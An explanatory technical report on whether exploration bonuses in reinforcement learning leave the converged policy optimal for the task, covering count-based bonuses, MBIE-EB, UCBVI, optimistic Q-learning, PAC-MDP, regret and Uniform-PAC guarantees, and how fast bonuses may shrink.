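# Whether exploration bonuses leave the converged policy optimal for the task

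## What is an exploration bonus, and when is the final policy optimal for the task?

An exploration bonus is extra reward that a reinforcement-learning agent receives for encountering novelty or uncertainty. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer chooses a task reward, such as points in a game, to express what the agent should achieve. Often that reward is so rare that an agent acting at random almost never receives it, so researchers add the bonus to keep the agent searching. They usually call the task reward "extrinsic" and the bonus "intrinsic".

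But the bonus also changes what the agent is maximising. An agent that has learned to seek novelty may earn a high total of reward plus bonus while doing badly at the task. Whether the policy it converges to is still optimal for the task depends on the bonus, the problem and the learning algorithm, and also on how one defines "converges" and "optimal".

### States, policies and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state after each action in each state, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. At every step the agent sees its state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. A reward k steps in the future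 is multiplied by γ^k.

A policy is any rule for choosing actions, and a stationary policy looks only at the current state. The value function V(s) of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows that policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. Its Q-function, written Q*, satisfies Bellman's equation:

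Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Under Q*, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor of five squares. The agent can move up or down in the middle three squares, and the run ends when it enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values are as follows:

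| Square | Move up | Move down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next to the top exit) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 (next to the goal) | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Down is the best move everywhere, but this depends on the discount γ. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, and at γ = 1, both moves from square 2 are worth 1 because the agent can still reach the goal after a detour. A policy is therefore optimal with respect to a particular reward and γ.

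### Why agents need a push

The agent has to estimate the numbers in that table from experience, and the experience it gets depends on what it does. Suppose the top exit gave a reward of 0.1, the agent started in square 2, and its first few runs happened to end at the top. Its estimate for going up is now positive and its estimate for going down is still zero. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will go up forever, collecting a discounted 0.09 per run when 0.9 was available two steps the other way. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same problem with slot machines, where a gambler who commits to whichever machine paid best after a few pulls may have chosen the wrong one. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that gamblers who instead keep sampling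 every machine forever waste what they have learned.

One simple remedy is to act at random a small fraction ε of the time. This guarantees that the agent keeps trying every action, but it spreads exploration evenly over actions the agent already understands and actions it has never tried. It also tends to fail when reaching the reward takes a long, specific sequence of moves. Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, give the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as the notorious example.

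An exploration bonus directs the agent's exploration. The simplest kind is based on counts. If the agent has taken an action n times in a state, the bonus adds something like β/√(n+1) to the value of taking it again. In the corridor with the tempting top exit, after 99 trips up, the bonus for going up has shrunk to β/10, while the bonus for the untried move down is still β. Once that difference exceeds 0.09, the agent goes down and finds the goal. Counting works, and has theoretical guarantees, in problems small enough to keep a separate count for each state and action. For images and other large state spaces, researchers instead use a learned measure of novelty, such as random network distillation, which uses a neural network's prediction error.

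In most of this work the agent adds the bonus to the reward itself and learns from the sum. Write r for the task reward at step t, b for the bonus and β for the bonus weight. The agent then maximises

J_mixed(π) = E[ Σ γ^t (r_t + β·b_t) ]

where π is the policy, while the designer judges it by

J_task(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ].

This report calls the first the mixed objective and a policy that maximises the second task-optimal.

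### Four questions

The question of whether a bonus leaves the final policy optimal can have four meanings, and answering it in one sense often does not answer it in the others.

One question is whether the best policy for the mixed objective is also optimal for the task. This compares two optimisation problems and involves no learning. The corridor shows that their solutions can differ. In the version where only the goal gives a task reward, suppose the agent starts in square 3 and collects a weighted bonus of 0.2 every time it enters square 2. Stepping down earns 1 and ends the run. Shuttling between squares 3 and 2 forever earns 0.2 on every other step, for a discounted total of 0.2/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.05. The policy that maximises the mixed objective therefore never reaches the goal, and its task value is zero. With a bonus of 0.1, shuttling is worth only about 0.53, so the agent goes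 straight down. The best policy changes at a bonus of 0.19, which is the difference between the two task values in the bottom row of the table.

Chen and colleagues state the general point that maximising the sum of task reward and bonus does not guarantee a policy that maximises task reward, though it can produce one. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves that, in an idealised task of reproducing a dictated sequence, adding a bonus of any weight β does not change the set of optimal policies. The bonus is never negative and depends only on the observations so far, and the agent gets more observations by producing more correct symbols, so whatever it does to earn more task reward can only add to its bonus. When the task reward is sparse, the proof also requires γ to be above (k − 1)/k, where k is the length of the sequence. Whether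 a bonus changes the optimal policy therefore depends on whether it favours different behaviour from the task reward, and not only on the size of β.

If the bonus fades to zero, the mixed objective becomes the task objective, so a conflict between the two early in training need not last. Designers can force this by shrinking the bonus's weight on a schedule. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this option in its formula for the total reward and warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the optimum. Some bonuses, such as β/√(n+1), shrink on their own as the agent gains experience. Others can persist, such as a bonus for surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the agent's model gave to what happened. Murphy shows that even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the randomness of the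 outcome, so a fair coin would keep producing a bonus of one bit per toss. A novelty bonus can also persist if the environment keeps changing. Chen and colleagues built a small navigation task with distracting dots whose positions changed at random in every episode, and an agent with a novelty bonus did worse there than one trained on task reward alone.

The learning algorithm may also fail to reach the optimum of its objective. Q-learning, a standard method that moves its estimates towards the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, converges in small problems provided the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. It may diverge when a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and methods that adjust the policy directly may stop at a local optimum. So even a bonus that doesn't change which policy is optimal can leave the agent stuck with a worse one. People use bonuses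 because an agent trained on task reward alone may never find the reward, even though it has the right objective.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) separates the objective from the learning algorithm by working out the maximising policies exactly, without training. There is no task reward, only the bonus, and the paper examines how much an agent finds out by following the best policy for that bonus. In its example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark, and playing with the display, which shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. With a count-based bonus and any horizon of 64 steps or more, every maximising policy skips the inspection.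 A better learning algorithm would only reach the uninformative policy more reliably.

The answer also depends on which policy is judged. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn the value of one policy from data that another collected. A designer can therefore let a bonus-driven policy gather experience and train a second policy on the task reward alone. The bonus never enters the second policy's objective, but the data may not cover enough of the problem. Chen and colleagues train such a pair. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) mention other work that separates the two roles, but object that this complicates training and leaves the exploring policy with as hard a problem as before. In the theory, Strehl and Littman similarly distinguish criteria that evaluate the policy an algorithm outputs at the end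 from criteria that evaluate the algorithm's own behaviour as it learns.

### When the bonus depends on the past

The bonus of 0.2 for entering square 2 was the same on every visit. A bonus that depends only on the state and action can be added to the reward function, which gives a new MDP. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. The new MDP's optimal policy may not be optimal for the task, but it does not change while the agent learns.

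Most exploration bonuses depend on the agent's history. Suppose the bonus for the nth entry into square 2 is 0.2/√n. An agent in square 3 that has never been to square 2 should step up, collect the bonus, come back and finish, because this earns 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01, against 1 for going straight down. Once it is back in square 3, it should go down, because a second detour would earn only 0.14 + 0.81 = 0.95. No rule that depends only on the current square can choose both moves. The visit count also carries over to the next run, so the best policy changes between runs.

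Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe this as hidden information. The counts determine the reward, but the agent does not observe them, so the reward for the same action appears to keep changing. The researchers compare it to a problem whose rewards differ on odd and even steps, given to an agent that cannot tell which kind of step it is on. An optimal policy based on the current observation alone may not exist in such a problem, yet standard algorithms search for one. Bonuses from neural networks have the same defect, because the network's weights change throughout training. The researchers' remedy is to add the counts, or a summary of them, to what the agent observes. "Square 3, never visited square 2" and "square 3, visited once" then become different states, each with a fixed best action, but the agent has many more states to learn about.

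In the corridor, the bonus is too small to affect any choice after one visit, and from then on the best policy for the mixed objective is the task-optimal one. With a history-dependent bonus that never becomes negligible, the best policy does not settle in this way, so it is unclear what the "converged policy" would have converged to.

### Regret and the PAC-MDP guarantee

Theorists mostly study regret rather than the policy the agent reaches in the limit. Regret is the total task reward the agent loses during learning, compared with always following an optimal policy. For undiscounted rewards, *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) computes it as the number of steps times the best achievable average reward, minus the reward the agent actually collected. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step goes to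 zero. The analysis assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, because otherwise one early mistake could leave it permanently in states with low reward.

The PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits the number of steps on which an agent acts badly. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, it requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm is more than ε below optimal on at most a polynomial number of steps, where the polynomial may involve the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Strehl and colleagues stress that the definition doesn't limit when those steps occur or how badly the agent acts on them. It could hardly limit the timing, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the problem and will make mistakes there while it learns. The guarantee also compares the agent with the best it could do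 from its current state, so an agent that has cut itself off from high-reward states can still count as near-optimal in the states it can still reach.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that neither guarantee ensures convergence to an optimal policy. An algorithm can satisfy the PAC criterion while falling short by ε/2 in every episode, and some do, because they stop learning once they are within ε. An algorithm with low regret can perform as badly as possible infinitely often, provided it does so ever more rarely. For example, if it fails in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it fails only a thousand times in the first million episodes but never stops failing. The paper proposes a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of errors at every tolerance ε at once. An algorithm that meets it converges to optimal policies with high probability,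 and the paper presents one for problems with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length.

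## Why do count-based bonuses end in near-optimal behaviour in small problems?

In a tabular problem, an agent can keep a separate count for every state and action and use it to work out roughly how wrong its estimates may be. After n tries of an action, the observed average typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If the agent adds a bonus of at least that size, the resulting estimate is, with high probability, no lower than the true optimal value, a property researchers call optimism. An agent that always takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate can choose a worse action only by overrating it, and each time it takes that action it collects data that tends to lower the estimate.

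The proofs for count-based bonuses use this idea to bound how much task reward the agent can lose. They measure that loss in different ways, and what they imply about the final policy depends heavily on the measure.

### One cycle of MBIE-EB

The standard example is MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), which Strehl and Littman analysed for discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent records n(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′), the number of times this led to state s′. Its model of the problem consists of an estimated reward R̂(s, a), which is the average reward so far for taking a in s, and an estimated transition probability T̂(s′ | s, a), which is n(s, a, s′)/n(s, a).

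The agent then adds the bonus and plans, by solving this equation for all states and actions together:

Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of T̂(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q̃(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

This is Bellman's equation for the estimated problem, with the bonus added to the reward. For a state-action pair it has never tried, the agent sets Q̃ to 1/(1 − γ), the highest value any policy could have. It then takes the action with the highest Q̃ in its current state, observes the result, updates the counts and plans again.

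Because the bonus is inside the equation, it affects decisions many steps away from the unfamiliar pair. Suppose γ = 0.9 in the corridor and the agent has never moved down from square 3, so that move has a planned value of 10. Once the agent has learned that moving down from square 2 leads to square 3, the move from square 2 has a planned value of at least 9. The agent will therefore walk through familiar squares to reach the untried move, whereas random exploration has no mechanism for seeking it out.

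The analysed version of MBIE-EB also ignores any data on a state-action pair after the first m tries, so n(s, a) never exceeds m and the bonus never drops below β/√m. Strehl and Littman added this limit mainly for the proof, which requires the agent to change its policy only a limited number of times.

### Why the planned values are optimistic

Write S and A for the numbers of states and actions, and δ for the failure probability the designer will accept. The theorem sets

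β = (1/(1 − γ)) · √( ln(2SAm/δ) / 2 ).

The bonus includes the factor 1/(1 − γ) because it has to cover uncertainty about everything that may follow the action. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with slot machines, where only the immediate payout is uncertain, so the bonus need only scale with the largest payout.

To prove optimism, fix one state-action pair and look at its first k tries. For the i-th try, let X_i be the reward received plus γ times the true optimal value of the state that followed. The agent cannot compute X_i, since it doesn't know the optimal values, but the proof can still use it. By Bellman's equation the mean of X_i is exactly Q*(s, a), and X_i always lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded, independent samples strays from its mean, then gives

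P[ Q*(s, a) − average of the X_i ≥ β/√k ] ≤ exp(−2β²(1 − γ)²) = δ/(2SAm).

There are SA state-action pairs and m possible values of k, so the probability that the average falls short by this much for any pair at any count is at most δ/2.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The agent can solve its planning equation by value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand side. The first guess is 1/(1 − γ) everywhere, which is at least Q*. Suppose the current values are all at least the optimal ones. Replacing them with the optimal values cannot raise the right-hand side, and it leaves the average of the X_i plus β/√k, which is at least Q*(s, a) by the inequality above. The new values are therefore also at least the optimal ones, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the agent's planned values never fall below Q*.

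Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples. An agent's samples may not be independent, but the inequality's limit on the probability of misleading data still applies, because the probability of observing any particular sequence of m outcomes is at most what it would be with independent draws. Strehl and Littman give an example with three states, where state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 is a dead end. An agent that has left state 2 exactly m times must have returned to state 1 the first m − 1 times, so it will estimate the probability of returning as 1 or (m − 1)/m, when the true probability is 1/2. But an agent rarely visits state 2 that often.

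### From optimism to a limit on losses

Let π be the policy the agent is following, V^π its true value and Ṽ its value in the agent's optimistic model. Since Ṽ is at least V*, the agent's shortfall V* − V^π is at most Ṽ − V^π. Both terms in this bound are values of π, which helps because the agent gathers data on exactly the states and actions that π visits. The proof works even if the agent knows very little about the optimal policy's path.

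Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, carry out this comparison for runs, or episodes, of H steps without discounting. Write P for the average over next states under the true transition probabilities and P̂ for the average under the estimated ones. If the rewards are known, the gap at step h is

Ṽ_h − V^π_h = b + (P̂ − P)Ṽ_{h+1} + P(Ṽ_{h+1} − V^π_{h+1}).

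The first term is the bonus for the current state and action, the second is the error from using the estimated model, and the third is the same gap one step later. Repeating the substitution to the end of the episode leaves a sum of bonuses and model errors along the path.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the model error, because the agent computed Ṽ from the same data as P̂. Azar and colleagues first replace Ṽ with the fixed function V*, which gives an error of about the same size as the bonus. They say this is why they chose a bonus of that size. Correcting for the replacement can multiply the later gap by up to 1 + 1/H per step, which compounds to less than e ≈ 2.72 over the episode, and it adds terms that matter less as data accumulates. Apart from those terms and random fluctuations that tend to cancel out, the agent's shortfall in an episode is at most a constant times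 the expected sum of the bonuses along its path.

The agent can therefore be far below optimal only while it is likely to visit state-action pairs it has rarely tried. Each such visit raises a pair's count, and there are only SA pairs, so these visits must eventually stop.

Strehl and Littman turn the same reasoning into a PAC-MDP guarantee, a limit on the number of steps at which the agent is more than ε below optimal. They call a pair "known" once the agent has tried it m times, and look at the agent's chance of meeting an unknown pair within a certain number of steps, long enough for later rewards to be negligible. If that chance is small, the shortfall has four sources: the rewards beyond the horizon, the small chance of meeting an unknown pair, the remaining error in the model and the leftover bonus. With a large enough m each contributes at most ε/4. If the chance is not small, the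 agent may do badly, but it is also likely to add to one of the counts. The counts can rise only SAm times in total, so with probability at least 1 − δ the number of bad steps is at most of order

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The best lower limit they knew of for any algorithm was of order SA/(ε(1 − γ)), so there is a wide gap between what the proof guarantees and what might be possible.

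They also show that, with high probability, an algorithm with few bad steps has a low average loss over a long enough run, and that the required length is polynomial. The loss at each step is the optimal value of the current state minus the discounted reward the agent goes on to collect.

The theorem's constants are very large. In the corridor, with its six state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, keeping the leftover bonus below ε/4 requires a limit m of about 190 million. Strehl and Littman used much smaller bonuses in their experiments. One experiment was RiverSwim, a row of six states where swimming left with the current earns 5 at the near end and swimming right against it earns 10,000 at the far end. With γ = 0.95, the best β they found was 0.4 times the largest reward, while the theorem's formula gives more than 25 times that reward. They also removed the limit m. The agent explored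 effectively, but the theorem does not cover these settings.

*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) proves that an algorithm whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n cannot be PAC-MDP.

### Why regret grows as √T

Adding up the bonuses over the whole of learning, instead of counting bad steps, gives a bound on regret. The k-th term 1/√k is at most 2(√k − √(k − 1)), because the function 1/√x is decreasing and its area between k − 1 and k is exactly that amount. Adding these from k = 1 to n, everything cancels except the last square root:

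1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n.

For n = 100 the sum is about 18.6 and the limit is 20.

Suppose the agent has taken T steps, spread over SA pairs. The sum of the 2√n terms is largest when the agent has tried each pair T/(SA) times, which gives SA · 2√(T/(SA)) = 2√(SAT). If the bonus is c/√n, all the bonuses so far add up to at most about 2c√(SAT), and regret is at most a constant times this, plus smaller terms. When T quadruples, this bound on regret roughly doubles, so the bound on average loss per step roughly halves.

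The bonuses shrink fast enough for the average loss to approach zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the total loss still grows without limit.

### R-MAX, UCBVI and optimistic Q-learning

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is an older and cruder form of optimism. The agent assumes that each state-action pair returns the maximum possible reward until it has tried that pair m times, and then switches to what it has observed. In effect, the bonus is as large as possible up to the threshold and zero afterwards.

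Ignoring logarithms, R-MAX and MBIE-EB have the same PAC-MDP bound, but they behave differently when some actions are obviously bad. MBIE-EB drops an action as soon as its optimistic estimate falls below that of another, whereas R-MAX has to try it m times regardless. Strehl and Littman tested this in SixArms, a problem where six actions lead with different probabilities to rooms with different rewards. MBIE-EB quickly ruled out the poor actions. R-MAX wasted many tries on them when m was high, and settled on a suboptimal policy when m was low.

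UCBVI, the algorithm of Azar and colleagues, is similar to MBIE-EB but works in episodes of H steps and has a regret bound. Over K episodes, it takes T = HK steps. Its simpler bonus is 7HL/√n, where L = ln(5SAT/δ). With this bonus and a large enough T, regret is at most of order H√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ. This improves on the bound for the earlier UCRL2 algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues by a factor of √S. UCRL2 allows for error in all S transition probabilities, while UCBVI allows for error only in a single number, the expected value of the next state.

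UCBVI's second bonus replaces the factor H with an estimate of how much the value of the next state varies. The value can vary by up to H at any single step, but not at every step, because the variances along an episode add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most H². This reduces the regret to order √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound for any algorithm up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds when T is at least H³S³A, which is 32 million steps for a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20-step episodes.

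Both algorithms store an estimate of the entire transition table. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, show that an agent can manage without one. Their version of Q-learning starts all its estimates at H and, on the t-th try of action a in state s at step h, updates

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_h(s, a) + α · [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + b ],

where b = c√(H³ι/t), c is a constant and ι = ln(SAT/p), with p the allowed failure probability. V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest current estimate in the next state, capped at H.

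Here the agent mixes each bonus into its stored estimates, so large early bonuses could in principle linger there. The learning rate α = (H + 1)/(H + t) limits this by putting most of the weight on roughly the latest 1/H of the tries. Jin and colleagues prove that the weighted average of all the bonuses added so far is never more than twice the newest one. The more obvious choice, α = 1/t, would weight all tries equally, including early ones made when the estimates for the next state were still badly wrong. Favouring recent tries reduces the effective sample to about t/H tries, which is why the bonus contains H³ where UCBVI's contains H².

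They contrast this with Q-learning that explores by occasional random actions. In their example, the agent must choose one particular action H/2 times in a row before it receives any reward. If its estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until it happens to do this, and the probability of that is at most A^(−H/2) per episode. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is less than one in a million.

In the table, n is the number of times the agent has tried the pair. The bounds omit logarithms, and the regret bounds hold for large T.

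| Algorithm | Bonus | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE-EB | β/√n, fixed after m tries | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps more than ε below optimal |
| R-MAX | maximal until m tries, then none | the same |
| UCBVI, simple bonus | 7HL/√n | regret H√(SAT) |
| UCBVI, variance bonus | depends on estimated variance | regret √(HSAT) |
| Q-learning, simple bonus | c√(H³ι/n) | regret √(H⁴SAT) |
| Q-learning, variance bonus | depends on estimated variance | regret √(H³SAT) |

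The comparison is slightly unfair to Q-learning, because its bounds also hold when the transition probabilities differ from one step of the episode to the next. In that setting, UCBVI's regret bound would be larger by a factor of √H, and the bound for the better version of Q-learning would exceed it by only a factor of √H.

All of these bounds depend on a horizon, either H or 1/(1 − γ). Qian and colleagues point out that designers often don't know the right horizon and would like to set it as high as possible, but the guarantees become empty as the horizon goes to infinity. Their algorithm doesn't use a horizon, but the designer has to supply an upper bound on how much the optimal long-run values differ between states.

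### What the bounds imply about the converged policy

MBIE-EB always reaches a final policy. The agent changes its policy only when it updates its model, which happens at most SAm times. After the last update, which may come arbitrarily late, it follows the policy that is optimal for its final model with the remaining bonuses included. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy is within ε of optimal in every state the agent keeps visiting, since otherwise the agent would take infinitely many bad steps.

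The final policy need not be optimal, and more experience won't improve it, so the agent's regret may grow in proportion to time. The policy is sure to be optimal in those states only if every suboptimal policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε. The designer has to choose ε in advance, usually without knowing how close the second-best policy is to optimal, and m grows as 1/ε².

Removing the limit m does not fully solve the problem, because the formula for β contains ln m, so the theorem gives no finite β for an agent that never stops learning. Dann and colleagues note that the confidence bounds of MBIE and similar algorithms hold for only a limited number of episodes, and that chance fluctuations will eventually violate them.

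Sublinear regret has the opposite weakness, because the agent keeps improving on average but may have bad episodes forever. If all episodes start in the same state, Jin and colleagues describe how to get a good policy anyway, by randomly choosing one of the K policies the agent has used. With probability at least 2/3, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most three times the average, which is small. For their simpler bonus, this gives an ε-optimal policy after about H⁵SA/ε² steps. The guarantee covers only the randomly chosen policy, so the policy from the last episode could still be bad.

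### The logarithm of time

Some algorithms keep returning to bad actions forever because their bonus contains a logarithm. UCRL2 uses confidence widths of the form √(ln k / n), where k is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The ln k term keeps the confidence bounds valid for as long as the agent runs. While the agent isn't taking an action, n stays the same but ln k keeps growing, so the action's optimistic estimate rises until it exceeds that of the best action and the agent tries it again.

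Suppose one of two actions is worse by 0.1, and an action tried n times in k episodes has a bonus of exactly √(ln k / n). The agent returns to the worse action whenever that action's bonus exceeds roughly 0.1, so after k episodes it has tried it about 100 · ln k times. These mistakes never stop, but they become extremely rare. The agent makes about 1,400 of them in the first million episodes and 2,100 in the first billion.

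Dann and colleagues make the same criticism of UCBVI. In its published form, T is the total length of the run, so fixing T in advance also fixes the logarithm, but then the guarantee holds only up to step T.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have sublinear expected regret in every problem and also make only finitely many mistakes of every size, so better mathematics cannot remove these repeated mistakes entirely. For example, suppose one slot machine pays out with probability 0.55, and a second pays out with probability 0.5 in one world and 0.6 in another. If the agent has some chance of giving up on the second machine for good after finitely many plays in the first world, it also has some chance of seeing the same payouts in the second world and giving up there, which loses an average of 0.05 per play forever. To rule this out, it has to keep returning to the second machine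 in the first world too, where every return is a mistake.

### How Uniform-PAC guarantees convergence

Accepting a small probability of permanent failure avoids this problem. Let Δ_k be the agent's expected loss in episode k, and N_ε the number of episodes in which Δ_k exceeds ε. Dann and colleagues' stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, requires that N_ε stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, S, A, H and ln(1/δ) for all ε > 0 simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ.

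For any ε > 0, only finitely many episodes have a loss Δ_k above ε, so after the last of them the loss stays at or below ε. Since this holds for every ε > 0, Δ_k converges to zero.

A tabular problem has only finitely many ways to assign an action to every state and step, so Δ_k can take only finitely many values, and it can converge to zero only by eventually staying at exactly zero. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is an episode after which the agent's policy is always optimal from the starting state.

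Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, achieves this with a confidence width of

φ = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step of the episode (for very small n, the double logarithm is set to zero). At each step the agent adds φ to the estimated reward and φ times the number of remaining steps to the estimated value of what follows.

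The important change is that the logarithm now depends on n instead of time. If the agent abandons an action, n and the bonus stop changing, so the passage of time alone never brings the agent back to it. The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the largest fluctuations of an average as the sample grows, and gives the fastest-shrinking width that remains valid for all n at once. A single ln n would also be enough for convergence, with somewhat wider bounds.

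The bonus on an abandoned action never reaches zero, but it does no harm because the action's estimate, even with the bonus included, is still below that of the action the agent prefers. The bonuses need to shrink only along the path the agent follows.

For small ε, the number of episodes in which UBEV loses more than ε is at most of order SAH⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Its regret, the usual measure of loss, is also low, of order √(H³SAT) for large T. In a brief test on randomly generated problems with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned significantly faster than UCBVI with the simple bonus. Dann and colleagues attribute this essentially to UBEV's narrower confidence width. They left extending UBEV to endless, discounted problems like MBIE-EB's for later work.

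Like the PAC-MDP guarantee, Uniform-PAC doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a criterion that also restricts the timing, requiring the loss at every step t to stay below a function of t. If that function shrinks to zero at a known rate, a designer who stops training at a given step can bound how far the current policy is from optimal.

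## How fast may a bonus shrink?

The bonuses in the proofs above shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action, so halving a bonus takes four times as many tries. A bonus that shrank as 1/n would halve after twice as many, and the agent could focus on the task much sooner. Kolter and Ng proved that a 1/n bonus is large enough for an agent to do well on average over the problems possible under its prior beliefs, but too small to ensure that it does well on whichever problem it actually faces.

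### Losing the better arm

Suppose an agent plays a slot machine with two arms. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The safe arm pays 0.45 on every pull, and the agent knows this, so only the risky arm carries a bonus, which is 1/n after n pulls. If k of those pulls paid out, the agent values the risky arm at k/n + 1/n, and it switches to the safe arm once this value falls below 0.45.

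After ten pulls, the risky arm's value is 0.5 with four successes and 0.4 with three. The agent therefore drops this arm, the better one, by the tenth pull if three or fewer of the first ten pulls would succeed. The probability of this is 176/1,024, or about 17%. After switching, the agent collects no more data on the risky arm, so the arm's value stays fixed and the agent loses an average of 0.05 per pull forever.

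The true risk is higher, because a few early failures can make the agent drop the better arm. Three failures at the start leave a value of 1/3, which is already too low, even if the next seven pulls would all have succeeded. Across all such sequences, the probability that the agent drops the better arm within ten pulls is 34%. Over an unlimited run, the probability is more than one half.

If the bonus is 1/√n, it is still 0.32 for the risky arm after ten pulls. The arm's value, including the bonus, would then be below 0.45 only if at most one pull had succeeded, which has a probability of about 1%. Counting the chance of dropping it earlier, the probability of dropping the arm within ten pulls is about 4%.

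The average of n pulls of the risky arm has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so a bonus of 1/√n is always two standard deviations. A bonus of 1/n is one standard deviation at n = 4 and a fifth of one at n = 100, so ordinary bad luck can lower the average by more than the bonus. Any bonus β/n^p with fixed β and p above 1/2 eventually becomes too small in the same way, though it takes longer when p is close to 1/2.

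Kolter and Ng's second theorem shows that for any bonus that never exceeds β/n^p, with p > 1/2, there is a problem on which the agent stays suboptimal by more than a fixed ε₀ for an unbounded number of steps, with probability above 0.15. Their proof also uses a risky arm, with an average reward of 3/4, and a safe one, with an average reward of 3/4 − ε₀. For p = 1, they consider the agent after about 64β²/3 pulls and set ε₀ = 3/(64β). With β = 1, that is about 21 pulls and a loss of 0.047 per pull.

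The loss can be tiny. With β = 1 and p = 0.6, the proof needs 4.4 million pulls, and ε₀ is less than a millionth. Kolter and Ng call the setting fairly extreme. In the theorem, β is also fixed before the problem is chosen. A designer who knows the tolerance ε in advance could use a 1/n bonus with a β large enough to cover the estimation error until that error falls below ε. But such a β grows as 1/ε, which removes much of the saving.

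### Why β needs a logarithm

A bonus of exactly 1/√n can also fail. Suppose the safe arm paid 0.4999. The agent would then drop the risky arm whenever its average fell about two standard deviations below 0.5. This is unlikely at any particular count, but the agent may pull the risky arm millions of times before the difference of 0.0001 between the arms makes it much less likely. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an average that runs forever will at some point fall more than any fixed number of standard deviations below its mean. As the difference between the arms shrinks, the probability of dropping the better one therefore approaches 1, although the loss per pull shrinks too.

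As in the proof for MBIE-EB, the total probability of failure over T counts must stay below δ. This leaves about δ/T for each count, so β has to grow with √ln(T/δ). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard bonus for slot machines as √(2 ln(T²/δ)/n), where T is the number of rounds. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5.8/√n. The designer must know the horizon T beforehand, both for this bonus and for the constant exploration level in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

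A double logarithm of n, as in UBEV, removes the need for T. The proof in *lil' UCB* (2013) first limits the sum of the rewards at checkpoints whose spacing grows geometrically, for example at counts of roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Between checkpoints the sum has little room to stray. There are only about ln n checkpoints up to count n, so the price of covering them all is a logarithm of ln n. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* writes the bonus as

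√( (ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n ).

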